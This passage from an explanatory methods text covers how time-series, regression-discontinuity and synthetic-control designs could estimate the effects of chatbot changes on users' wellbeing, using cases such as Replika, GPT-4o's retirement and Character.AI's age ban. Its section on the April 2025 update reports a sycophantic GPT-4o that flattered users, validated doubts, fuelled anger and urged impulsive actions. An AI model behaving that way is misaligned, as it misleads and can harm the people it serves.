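A straight line is often a poor forecast because people's moods also vary with the season and the news. Bayesian structural time series, a forecasting method that Kay Brodersen and colleagues adapted in 2015 to estimate the effects of events, is more flexible. Researchers fit a model only to data from before the event. The model combines a level that can drift from day to day, regular patterns such as a weekly cycle, and predictive controls, which are other series that usually move with the outcome but that the event cannot affect. Researchers then forecast the outcome for the days after the event and subtract the forecast from what they observed.

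Suppose that in the earlier example, loneliness among the chatbot's users has usually risen by 0.5 points when loneliness in an unrelated forum rises by 1 point. If loneliness in the forum unexpectedly rises by 1 point in week 21, the projection for the chatbot's users rises from 22.1 to 22.6, and the estimated jump falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

The method is called Bayesian because it produces a probability distribution of forecasts instead of a single forecast. The distribution widens over time as the level drifts. If the level wanders at random, then after 14 days the typical error from drift is about 3.7 times the daily drift, and after 90 days it is about 9.5 times. A sudden shock is therefore much easier to detect than a gradual effect over several months.

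Stockton and colleagues explain that researchers can check a control by testing whether the event affected it. If upset users of a companion app also start posting in a mental health forum, using that forum as a control would subtract part of the effect. A valid control can still miss other causes of distress. A film forum may track the general mood in December, but it can't account for a rumour that spreads only among the app's users.

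### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. People whose companions had flirted with them now got replies such as "let's change the subject". In late March, the company let people who had signed up before February switch back to the old version.

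De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
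| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The team compared averages before and after the event without projecting a trend, but it made two useful checks. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal, whereas it fell by 1 point around the same date in 2022 and by 4 points after a different Replika update in June 2023. The rise was therefore not just a seasonal pattern or a reaction that any update would provoke.

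The removal almost certainly upset people. The change in the forums was abrupt and large, and many users gave the removal as the reason. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that a classifier had labelled as sad, and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 60 linked it to changes in the person's Replika.

The evidence on mental health is weaker. The fivefold rise in the share of posts about mental health problems starts from only four posts, so allowing for chance alone, the true rise could be anything from twofold to nearly twentyfold. The researchers found these posts with a dictionary of phrases such as "I feel alone", which can't distinguish a crisis from a passing remark. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as the "first causal evidence" that changes to an app can damage mental health. De Freitas and colleagues write in their abstract that the event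 triggered worse mental health, but acknowledge when discussing the forum data that the design cannot establish causation.

They also randomly assigned users of companion apps to imagine different updates. Among the 320 people in the analysis, those who imagined their companion had become cold and rejecting scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. When the company in the scenario also offered a way to return to the old companion, the score after a cold update was 39. Random assignment supports a causal conclusion, but only about how people expect to feel in an imagined situation.

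*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review article, reports that the negative reaction on Reddit lasted for close to a month. The data covered only 26 days from the removal onwards, so they don't show when the reaction ended. The same review describes a survey in which users who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse wellbeing. The survey compared different users, and those who were already depressed may have been more likely to feel that their companion's identity had changed.

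### Nineteen disruptions on Reddit

Any single event could coincide with something else, so Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied many events in *Disrupted Companionship*. They searched for news about 79 widely used apps and about services that had already closed, and catalogued 30 changes that took place between February 2023 and May 2026. The changes included the closure of the companion app Soulmate, Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, and an experiment in which the app Chai showed users only their last 14 days of messages.

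Nineteen of the 30 events had a clear date and enough activity on Reddit for analysis. For these, the team collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the period from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. They used classifiers to label each post and comment for anxiety, depression, stress, suicidal expression and loneliness, and a word list to score how positive and how emotionally intense grief-related language was. As predictive controls, they used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa over the same periods.

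Their model has the same four terms as the segmented regression above, plus the three controls. Unlike Bayesian structural time series, it uses the data from before and after each event together. It is also hierarchical, meaning it estimates each event's effect and the average across events at the same time, and pulls noisy estimates towards the average. For example, if the true effects vary between events by about as much as the typical error in one event's estimate, the model's estimate for an event will be roughly halfway between the average and the estimate from that event's data alone.

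The table shows the immediate jump for an event with average characteristics.

| Outcome | Jump | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1% to +25% |
| Odds of anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +21% |
| Odds of stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +12% |
| Emotional intensity of grief language | +0.23 SD | −0.13 to +0.58 SD |

These changes are modest. If 2 percent of posts expressed suicidal thoughts before an event, an 11.5 percent rise in the odds would bring the figure to about 2.2 percent. The SD in the last row measures variation in the forums' daily scores, not differences between people, so it can't be compared with the SDs in surveys.

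Two of the four intervals include zero because Do and colleagues reported the largest set of effects in which they expected no more than 5 percent to have the wrong sign. By that rule, they found no reliable average jump in loneliness or depression. Stress fell by about 0.4 percent a day relative to the earlier trend, a rate that would erase the initial jump in about 15 days.

The kind of event seemed to matter more. Some events removed or severely restricted something that users' relationships with a chatbot depended on, as when Replika ended erotic role-play. After these events, the jump in the odds of suicidal expression was 46 percent larger than after others (interval 10 to 91 percent). When the company offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations, the jump in the odds of loneliness was 49 percent larger (interval 7 to 108 percent). This difference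 shrank quickly enough to disappear in about ten days. Whether the company had explained the change beforehand made no reliable difference to the immediate jumps.

The model's equation has no term for autocorrelation. With a correlation of 0.6 between one day and the next, the 14 days after an event would provide only about as much information as four independent days, so the estimates for single events could be much less certain than they look. The problem is probably smaller for the average across events. If errors scatter the 19 events' estimates more widely, the model will treat the extra scatter as real variation between events and widen the interval around the average accordingly. This adjustment works less well when several events affect the same forum within a few months, because their errors are related.

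### Which events get studied, and who posts about them

Do and colleagues chose their events in a way that could produce jumps even if the events had no effect. They included a change only if it ended users' access to a companion or there was a record of users objecting to it. This partly selects events by their outcome. Suppose 100 updates have no effect, but the odds of distressed posts rise or fall by chance after each one, with an SD of 5 percent. A list of only the 20 updates with the largest rises would show an average rise of about 7 percent.

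The bias in the real study is probably smaller, because the team looked for objections in news reports and company statements, not for rises in its own measures. The rule also picks out changes that did upset people. But the averages in the table then describe controversial changes, so a developer can't use them to predict the effect of a routine update. The researchers acknowledge that their list may over-represent visible controversies and recommend that future studies choose events without looking at users' reactions.

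Selection is a less convincing explanation for the larger jumps after events that disrupted relationships. The objection rule applied to the 8 events that left relationships largely intact, but not to the 11 withdrawals and closures in the catalogue, all of which were disruptive. If the rule inflated the estimates, it should have done so more for the milder events, making the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

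But a change in who posts could explain that difference. Suppose 1,000 of a forum's 10,000 members are distressed, and on an ordinary day 1 percent of members post. Distressed members write 10 of the 100 posts. After an unpopular update, 5 percent of the distressed members post and 2 percent of the others. Distressed members now write 50 of 230 posts, so their share has risen from 10 to 22 percent even though nobody feels worse. Updates that disrupt relationships more probably also draw more upset people into the forum. Posts in the Replika forums quadrupled after the removal, so the mix of people posting could easily have changed.

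Following the same people before and after the event would help, but forum posts provide no information about members on days when they don't post. A developer could do better by choosing a random sample of users before it announces a change and surveying them every week, including those who leave. If loneliness scores have an SD of 10 points and 2,500 people answer each week, the standard error of the weekly average is only about 0.2 points. Very upset people may still stop answering, which the developer can check for by comparing their earlier scores with those of people who kept answering.

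News coverage is harder to separate from the event. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s in October 2025, after legal and regulatory pressure over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. People in its forums had reason to mention that death when discussing the ban. A classifier could label such posts as suicidal expression, and reading about a suicide may also distress people who would not lose access. Forums about films and Alexa can't correct for either problem, because their members have much less reason to discuss the ban.

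Even if the events caused all of the jumps, two weeks is too short to show lasting harm. People may later recover, move to another app or spend more time with friends. A return to normal in the posts would not prove that people felt better, because those who were distressed may have left the forum.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the dates. GPT-5 first replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI restored it after protests. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and did so on 13 February.

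This history makes it hard to choose a "before" period. Suppose 2 percent of posts by GPT-4o users express distress until the announcement in January, 4 percent do so over the next 15 days, and 5 percent do so once the model has gone. If a researcher treats 13 February as the event and fits a straight line to the previous 90 days, the line will slope upward and project about 3.2 percent for that day. The estimated jump is then 1.8 percentage points, although distress has risen by 3 points since before the announcement. Using the announcement as the event date would avoid this mistake, but the estimate would combine the effect of the news with the effect of losing the model.

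Earlier changes also complicate the analysis. The 90 days before the September announcement include the August removal and the protests that followed. Stockton and colleagues faced the same problem when they studied a Texas abortion ban that took effect during the Covid-19 pandemic. They made forecasts under many assumptions about how the pandemic affected the outcome, and gave more weight to the forecasts whose assumptions had best predicted data from before the ban. Researchers could treat the August removal the same way, but they would have only a few weeks of data to estimate how its effects were fading.

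Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts on X, published between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked in August and again, at a higher level, around GPT-4o's final retirement. These peaks show when people protested, but they can't be used to estimate an effect on wellbeing. A protest hashtag has no normal period before the event from which to project a trend, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use it.

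People can also protest for reasons other than distress. About 40 percent of the posts with clear enough content gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37 percent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, but 29 percent appealed to users' rights and 28 percent complained that there was no equivalent alternative. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes people who had spent a long time building working routines around GPT-4o and felt that the company had thrown that effort away. Their loss was real, but a loneliness questionnaire might not detect it.

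The share of posts that seem to express attachment also depends on whose posts researchers read. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the August removal and found expressions of attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. Naito stopped after two days because OpenAI kept updating GPT-5 without documenting the changes, so later posts might have been reactions to a different version. A developer has a record of every update, so it could avoid this problem.

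*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that posts about emotional uses of ChatGPT, including mental health support and attachment to models, began to rise in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. A segmented regression would show this more as a change in trend (b3) than as a jump. The new model may have encouraged emotional use, but the release also attracted new customers. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile app revenue rose 22 percent on the day of the announcement. If the newcomers were more interested in conversation than earlier users, emotional posts would have become more common even if existing users had not changed.

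Studies with stronger measures are still missing. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of people's dependence on AI companions and their reactions when a companion was lost or changed. Half of the studies were purely qualitative, and most of the evidence of distress came from what people wrote online or told interviewers rather than from standard psychological scales. The reviewers conclude that the studies show associations but cannot establish causes, and call for research that follows people over time.

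### Why distress at a loss does not settle whether use was harmful

A time series around a chatbot's withdrawal can't show whether users' grief reflects unhealthy dependence, as some people believe, or the loss of something that was helping them, as others do. This is because it contains no data on how users would have felt if they had never started using the chatbot. The table gives three possible histories for the same group of users, with higher scores meaning more loneliness.

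| Effect of having used the chatbot | If they had never started | While using it | Just after losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 | 50 | 56 |
| None | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Harmful | 45 | 50 | 56 |

Researchers would see a rise from 50 to 56 in every case. They could correctly conclude that the withdrawal made people 6 points lonelier, but they would need the missing column to know whether the chatbot had been good for them.

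People grieve for many things that were good for them. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things, the users expected to mourn their Replika (64 points out of 100) more than a favourite app, car or brand, but less than a pet (75). Few people would take the score for pets as evidence that pets harm their owners. People can also grieve for a relationship that was bad for them, so the strength of their grief is a poor guide to whether what they lost was helping or harming them.

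## What can a sharp cutoff show, in time, age or a risk score?

Companies and governments often treat people differently on either side of a cutoff, such as an age limit or a test score threshold. People just above the cutoff are usually much like people just below it, so comparing the two groups can come close to a randomised experiment even if nobody took a baseline. Researchers call this design regression discontinuity.

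*Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) describes a typical example. In 1965 the US government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for money from Head Start, a programme for young children in poor families. The last county on the list was hardly poorer than the first one to miss out. Jens Ludwig and Douglas Miller later compared counties on either side of the cutoff and found that, in the counties that got help, fewer children died of causes Head Start could prevent.

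### Comparing people at the cutoff

Suppose a companion app gives its users the loneliness questionnaire, and everyone who scores 60 or more gets a feature that encourages them to contact friends. The score that decides who gets the feature is called the running variable. Suppose also that without the feature, people's average score three months later would be 20 + 0.6 × their first score, and that the feature lowers it by 3 points.

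| People compared | Average later score, below 60 | Average later score, 60 or above | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scores of 50–60 and 60–70 | 53.0 | 56.0 | +3.0 |
| First scores of 58–60 and 60–62 | 55.4 | 53.6 | −1.8 |
| At the cutoff itself | 56.0 | 53.0 | −3.0 |

People who got the feature were lonelier to begin with, so a comparison over a wide range makes it look harmful. This bias shrinks as the range narrows, and disappears in the gap between two limits:

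effect at the cutoff = (average as the first score falls towards 60) − (average as it rises towards 60)

Few people score almost exactly 60, so researchers usually fit a line to the data on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff. They have to choose a bandwidth, which is how far from the cutoff they include data. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) describes this choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. A wide bandwidth includes more people, but a straight line may miss the right value at the cutoff if the true relationship is curved. A narrow bandwidth reduces that error but makes the estimate noisier.

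Fitting lines also requires a larger sample. If people are spread evenly across the bandwidth, the design needs about four times as many people as a randomised trial. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD would then take about 1,600 people on each side of the cutoff, compared with 400 in each arm of a trial.

The main assumption is that without the feature, average loneliness would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. This fails if people can choose which side they are on. If users learn that a score of 60 unlocks the feature, those who most want help may exaggerate their loneliness to get it. Researchers check for this by counting the people at each score. If about 1,000 people have each nearby score, but 700 score 59 and 1,300 score 60, some people probably raised their scores to reach 60. Researchers also check that nothing determined earlier, such as age, jumps at the cutoff.

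A study that passes these checks still estimates the effect only for people near the cutoff. It would show what the feature does for someone who scores about 60, but not whether it would help someone who scores 40 or 80.

### Using a date as the cutoff

A developer could treat the moment it switches models as the cutoff, with time as the running variable, and compare users just before and just after the switch. The economists Catherine Hausman and David Rapson reviewed studies of this kind in 2018 and explained why such studies provide weaker evidence than an ordinary regression discontinuity. Cattaneo and Titiunik also find most of them hard to reconcile with the traditional design.

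In the loneliness example, chance helps decide who scores 59 and who scores 61. When the cutoff is a date, everyone crosses it together, so chance plays no part in who is on which side. A rival chatbot released on the same afternoon would also affect everyone after the switch and nobody before it. Counting observations on each side can't reveal sorting, because time passes at the same rate on both. A developer can at least check whether the number of active users jumps at the cutoff, which would suggest that different people are using the product.

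Autocorrelation also means that a short window contains little information. With a correlation of 0.6 between consecutive days, a week of daily averages carries about as much information as two independent days. Researchers can add earlier and later weeks, but their estimate then depends on modeling the trend correctly.

Even a change whose date is known exactly may not produce a jump. If the company announces it in advance, people may react early. If a tenth of users get the new model each day, the average moves by only a tenth of the effect each day, which ordinary variation can easily hide. Some outcomes also change too slowly to show a jump. A model that gradually draws people away from their friends could make them much lonelier within a year without any visible change in the first week.

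An interrupted time series can measure a slow effect, but only by projecting the old trend over a long period. A discontinuity in time depends less on that projection because it uses a short window, but it estimates only the immediate jump. It works best when the switch is instant and the outcome, such as conversation length, can change within minutes. As the window widens, the design becomes more like a segmented regression.

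In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 838,000 WildChat conversations to test whether new versions of GPT narrowed the range of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. They used a related method, the regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in slope instead of a jump. Their cutoffs were the dates when the WildChat site switched models, which were usually later than OpenAI's release dates.

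On Qiu and colleagues' main measure, the trend in the diversity of users' ideas turned downwards at all three version switches they could study. They argue that confounders usually change smoothly and that other companies' releases did not coincide with the switches. But a new version can attract different users on the day it arrives, so they also followed the most active 1 percent of users and adjusted for who was writing. In this analysis, diversity fell on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, neither of them the main measure. They cite Hausman and Rapson's concerns and call their results early-stage evidence. The diversity of people's ideas may also have little to do with their wellbeing.

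### The sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company withdrew it within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) gives more detail on the final stage of the rollback.

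| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | All users had it |
| Sunday 27 April, late at night | OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the previous version, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

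The episode has some advantages for research. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had little chance to react early. OpenAI also withdrew the update soon after releasing it, so a researcher can look for an effect that appears at the release and reverses at the withdrawal. The reversal is harder to interpret because by then many people had read about the problem and the new instructions had already reduced it.

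The effect would come from the whole update, not from sycophancy alone. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and more recent data. It had also begun to reward the model for responses that users gave a thumbs up. In its early assessment, OpenAI said these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some outcomes can change within three days. The model's agreement with users could change immediately, as could users' ratings, the length of their conversations and perhaps their mood that evening. Users might also announce more rash decisions, such as quitting a job or stopping a medicine. Friendships would barely have changed in that time. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, covers the past two weeks, so someone who answered it on 28 April would have been describing at least ten days without the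 update.

The update was fully live, without the softer instructions, from Friday to Sunday night. People probably use ChatGPT differently at weekends, so comparing those days with the previous Tuesday and Wednesday would be misleading. The previous weekend would be the natural comparison, but it was Easter weekend.

A developer could instead compare the affected weekend with several ordinary ones. Suppose users' average mood varies by 0.03 SD from one weekend to another because of news and weather. With eight ordinary weekends, the standard error of the comparison is then at least 0.03 × √(1 + 1/8), or about 0.032 SD, however many people answer. The developer could reliably detect an effect on mood only if it were about 0.09 SD or larger. A smaller effect could still have mattered, because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

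This analysis would require a record, down to the minute, of which model version and standing instructions produced each reply. It would also require a short mood survey that had already been running for weeks with a random sample of users, including people who did not open ChatGPT that weekend. Records of who got the update on Thursday and who got it on Friday would be especially useful. If OpenAI chose the order at random, it could compare the two groups on the same day, which would remove the effects of news and weekends.

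OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it. Those users seemed to like it, but the test relied on measures such as ratings and usage. Asking the same people about their mood or recent decisions would have given better evidence about harm than any analysis based on the release date. Following them for longer might also have revealed effects that take weeks to appear.

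Outside researchers have much less data. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* found an average of 125 eligible posts a day in the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, of which about 2 percent expressed attachment or companionship. At that rate, three days would contain about 8 such posts. Chance alone could easily make it 4 or 13, so a 50 percent rise would be indistinguishable from chance. Comparing whole months would provide more data, but posts expressing attachment or companionship had been increasing since May 2024, long before the update.

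In the same study, the choice of dates could also shape the result, because the model allowed trends to change only on the dates of twelve major releases. Posts about AI sentience appeared to change course on 30 July 2024, when OpenAI released Advanced Voice Mode. If something else had changed the trend a few weeks earlier, the model would still have had to place the change on a release date. The researchers don't make formal causal claims, partly because related product releases came close together.

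### When the date is unclear

Companies often test a new feature on some users before releasing it to everyone, so its effects may begin before the official launch date. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, studied an AI tool that drafts petitions on Change.org. The site tested the tool for 26 weeks before launching it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada in October 2023. The researchers didn't know which users had the tool during the test, or what share of them did. Change.org was also experimenting with the tool's instructions, which changed petitions sharply in some weeks.

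Corpus and colleagues therefore excluded all 26 weeks. They estimate that access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words longer but did not make petitions more likely to attract comments or signatures. If they had instead looked for a jump on the launch date, and a third of users already had the tool by then, they would have found a jump of only about 36 words, because a third of the effect would already have been present in the "before" period.

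Leaving out a test period avoids this mistake but puts half a year between the "before" and "after" data. Much else can change in that time, so the researchers could no longer assume the two sides were alike and needed a comparison with Australia, where the tool arrived eleven weeks later. A brief test on a small share of users, like OpenAI's, is less of a problem because it barely affects the average.

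Outsiders may not know that a model has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of GPT-5 from mid-August and early October, both run through OpenAI's interface for developers. By October, the balance between the model's good and bad behaviour had reversed, while results for GPT-4o were about the same. OpenAI may have changed GPT-5 without renaming it, or the two sets of tests may have differed in some detail. Either way, the model's name and release date were a poor guide to how it behaved in a particular month.

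### What users say changed

Knowing the exact date of a change doesn't show which part of it affected people. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users complained that newer models had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, gave GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same scripted messages in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. They ran each scenario five times per model, and a language model rated all 2,100 replies.

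| Average rating (out of 10) | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the other two were. In a scenario about a child who self-harms, GPT-4o's rating for detecting the crisis was 3.6 when the child began to disclose it, whereas GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken a change in how the models handled safety for a loss of empathy.

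That conclusion is stronger than the ratings support. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, and many of the people who complained were comparing GPT-4o with the full version. The scripted conversations lasted ten turns, so they couldn't reproduce months of shared jokes and memories. The empathy ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to show. With 70 conversations per model, the usual sample-size rule implies that a difference would have to be at least about a third of a point to be reliably detected.

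The study shows that users' descriptions are an unreliable guide to what a company changed. If average mood falls when a developer replaces one model with another, and nothing else happened that day that could explain it, the developer can attribute the fall to the replacement but not specifically to lost warmth. Even if most complaints mention warmth, the new model may also have given different advice or responded differently to a crisis. To separate these effects, the developer would have to vary warmth, advice and crisis responses one at a time.

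### Turning 18 on Character.AI

An age limit avoids some of the problems with a cutoff date. People reach the age on every day of the year, so the news in any particular week can't explain a change at the limit. In the United States, for example, the death rate rises from about 92 to about 99 per 100,000 at the 21st birthday, when people can legally buy alcohol.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, which Do and colleagues report was due by late November 2025, creates an age cutoff. Researchers could compare the wellbeing of users just under and just over 18, but there seems to be no published study that does this.

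The effect being estimated would depend on when researchers compared the two age groups. When the ban began, someone a month short of 18 lost access for about a month, while someone a month past 18 kept it. A comparison soon afterwards would estimate the effect of losing access briefly. A year later, people just under 18 would have been without open-ended chat for a year, and people just over 18 would have had it for only a few weeks. A comparison then would mostly estimate the effect of getting access. Neither estimate would show what years of use do to a teenager or apply to 13-year-olds.

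The most obvious problem is that other things also change at 18. Many people finish school, move from child to adult mental health services, or gain access to other adult products. Researchers could allow for this with a difference-in-discontinuities design, which takes the jump in outcomes at the 18th birthday under the ban and subtracts the jump at the same birthday before the ban existed. Suppose average loneliness was 1 point higher just after the birthday than just before it in the years before the ban, and is 1 point lower with the ban in place. The design would then estimate that gaining access lowers loneliness by 2 points.

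effect of access = (−1) − (+1) = −2

Access would then lower loneliness by 2 points, although the simple comparison shows only 1. *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (2024) develops methods of this kind and applies them to the debts of Italian towns. For Character.AI, the correction assumes that the other effects of turning 18 stayed the same, so it would fail if rival chatbots introduced their own age limits at about the same time. It would also need survey answers from before the ban.

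Teenagers can also lie about their age. Researchers should use the birth dates that users gave before the company announced the ban, since a sudden surplus of people claiming to be just over 18 would be a sign of sorting. Some will have lied earlier, and others will find ways around the ban, so the line won't separate people with access perfectly. Researchers call this a fuzzy design. Suppose 20 percent of users just under 18 still have open-ended chats, compared with 80 percent just over 18, and average loneliness is 1.2 points lower just over the line. If turning 18 affects loneliness only through these chats, the effect on people whose use depends on the rule is:

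−1.2 / (0.8 − 0.2) = −2 points

Consent rules can also distort a comparison at an age cutoff. A study may need a parent's permission to survey a 17-year-old but not an 18-year-old. Teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents would then be missing only from the younger group, which could create a jump in average loneliness at the cutoff even if access had no effect. Counting respondents by age would help reveal the problem, but asking for parents' permission on both sides would probably be impractical. A company could instead compare something it already records, such as how often people return to the app, although that is a poor measure of how they feel.

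### A risk score that changes the model

ChatGPT can switch to another model during a sensitive conversation. If a developer makes such decisions with a numerical risk score, the threshold for switching is another possible cutoff. Suppose a classifier scores each message from 0 to 1 and sends those scoring 0.80 or more to a more cautious model. The developer could compare people whose messages scored 0.79 with people whose messages scored 0.81. This is also a proposal, as no published study seems to have used such a cutoff to estimate an effect on users.

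The comparison would estimate the effect of sending a borderline message to the cautious model instead of the usual one. The outcome could be whether the person contacted a helpline that day, or how they said they felt in a survey a week later. The comparison can work as long as the score determines which model replies and the developer has a record of it, even if the score isn't an accurate measure of distress.

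Users can't see their scores, so they are less likely to land precisely on their preferred side of the cutoff than they would be with a questionnaire. But they may notice when the model changes and learn which words to avoid. A person who wants to keep talking to the usual model might then describe suicidal thoughts as a story about a friend. If enough people do this, comparing the number of messages just below and just above the 0.80 cutoff could reveal it.

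Because a conversation contains many messages, it is easy to choose the wrong running variable. Suppose the developer uses the highest score in each conversation. The cautious model would lower some later scores if it calms people down and might raise them if it annoys people, so the treatment would affect the variable that is supposed to decide who gets it. It is safer to use the score of the first message that comes near the cutoff, before any switch has happened. Some people who score 0.79 on that message will cross the cutoff a few messages later, so the comparison is fuzzy.

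The developer also has to check what else happens at 0.80. If the same score brings up a helpline number or alerts staff, the jump will combine those effects with the effect of the cautious model. The developer also shouldn't judge the result by whether a classifier finds less distress in the rest of the conversation, because the two models' styles may affect the labels. A survey avoids that problem but requires a large sample. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would take about 6,400 answers on each side of the cutoff, so if 5 percent of people reply, the developer would have to contact 128,000 people on each side. It would also have to check that the cautious model hadn't changed who replied.

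The people at greatest risk may score 0.95 or more, and a comparison at 0.80 can't show how the cautious model affects them. Its suggestion to call a friend might help someone with mild distress but make a suicidal person feel dismissed. Lowering the cutoff for some users and raising it for others would reveal effects at more scores, but a developer could hardly justify withholding a safeguard from people in obvious danger just to measure how well it works.

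## Can unaffected places or groups supply the missing comparison?

When a government blocks a chatbot, everyone in the country loses it on the same day. People in other countries keep it, so they can help show what would have happened without the block. But no single country is just like the one with the block, and a researcher who can choose freely may pick the country that gives the most striking result. Synthetic control, a method Abadie and Gardeazabal introduced in 2003, chooses the comparison by calculation, as Abadie explains in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2020).

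### A weighted mix of regions

Researchers first list the unaffected places that could reasonably serve as comparisons, called the donor pool. A computer then gives each donor a weight, choosing the weights that make the donors' weighted average match the affected place as closely as possible before the event. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. This weighted average is called the synthetic control. The researchers keep the same weights after the event, and the gap between the affected place and the synthetic control is their estimate of the effect.

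Suppose a region blocks chatbots after three yearly surveys of loneliness, and three other regions do not.

| Average loneliness | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | After the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the block | 49 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Donor A | 46 | 47 | 49 | 50 |
| Donor B | 52 | 51 | 51 | 52 |
| Donor C | 50 | 52 | 50 | 49 |
| Half A, half B | 49 | 49 | 50 | 51 |

Half of A plus half of B matches the region exactly in all three surveys, so C gets no weight. After the block, the synthetic control is at 51 and the region is at 50, so the estimated effect is −1 point. Difference-in-differences with a plain average of the three donors would have given about +0.1, because it assumes the region would have changed as much as the average donor.

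Real applications also tend to use only a few donors. Abadie's main example is the effect of reunification on West Germany's income per person. Only five of the 16 industrialised countries considered get any weight: Austria (0.42), the United States (0.22), Japan (0.16), Switzerland (0.11) and the Netherlands (0.09). In the decade before reunification, income per person averaged $15,809 in West Germany and $15,802 in the synthetic version, compared with $14,817 in Austria alone.

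A close match over a long period suggests that the mix also resembles the affected place in ways nobody measured. For example, rising rents might make people lonelier in places with many young tenants. Difference-in-differences can't correct for this, because the effect of having many young tenants changes over time. But if loneliness in the mix has matched loneliness in the affected region through several rises and falls in rents, the two probably have a similar share of young tenants. With only three surveys, as in the example, a good match could easily be luck. The risk grows with the number of donors, since there are more ways to combine them to match random noise.

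The method needs a series of group averages from before the event, but it doesn't need a measurement of each person from before they first used a chatbot, or even answers from the same people each time. *Synthetic Difference in Differences for Repeated Cross-Sectional Data* (Morin, 2024) adapts a related method to surveys that question different people in each round. Many countries were running such surveys long before ChatGPT came out. If the event is a product launch, the earlier rounds measure how the population was doing before anyone there had the product. If the event is a block on access, the earlier rounds only have to predate the block, and the method then estimates the effect of losing access.

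### Pretending that the event happened elsewhere

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, researchers run placebo tests. They treat each donor in turn as if it had been affected, build a synthetic version of it from other places, and measure the gap.

In the example, the best match for donor C is about 18 percent A and 82 percent B. After the block, C is 2.6 points below this mix, although C had no block. This gap is larger than the one in the region with the block, but the mix was also a poor match for C beforehand, with a typical error of 1.2 points. Abadie therefore recommends dividing the typical gap after the event by the typical gap before it. The ratio for C is about 2.2. The region with the block has the highest ratio of the four because its match beforehand was exact.

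The p-value is the share of all places, including the affected one, whose ratio is at least as high as the affected place's. Here it is 1 in 4, or 0.25, so even the most extreme result possible is weak evidence. Reaching the usual 5 percent threshold takes at least 19 donors. With Italy as the affected country and the other 26 European Union members as donors, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/27, or about 4 percent. This calculation also treats every country as equally likely to have had the event, which is rarely true.

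### When no mix matches

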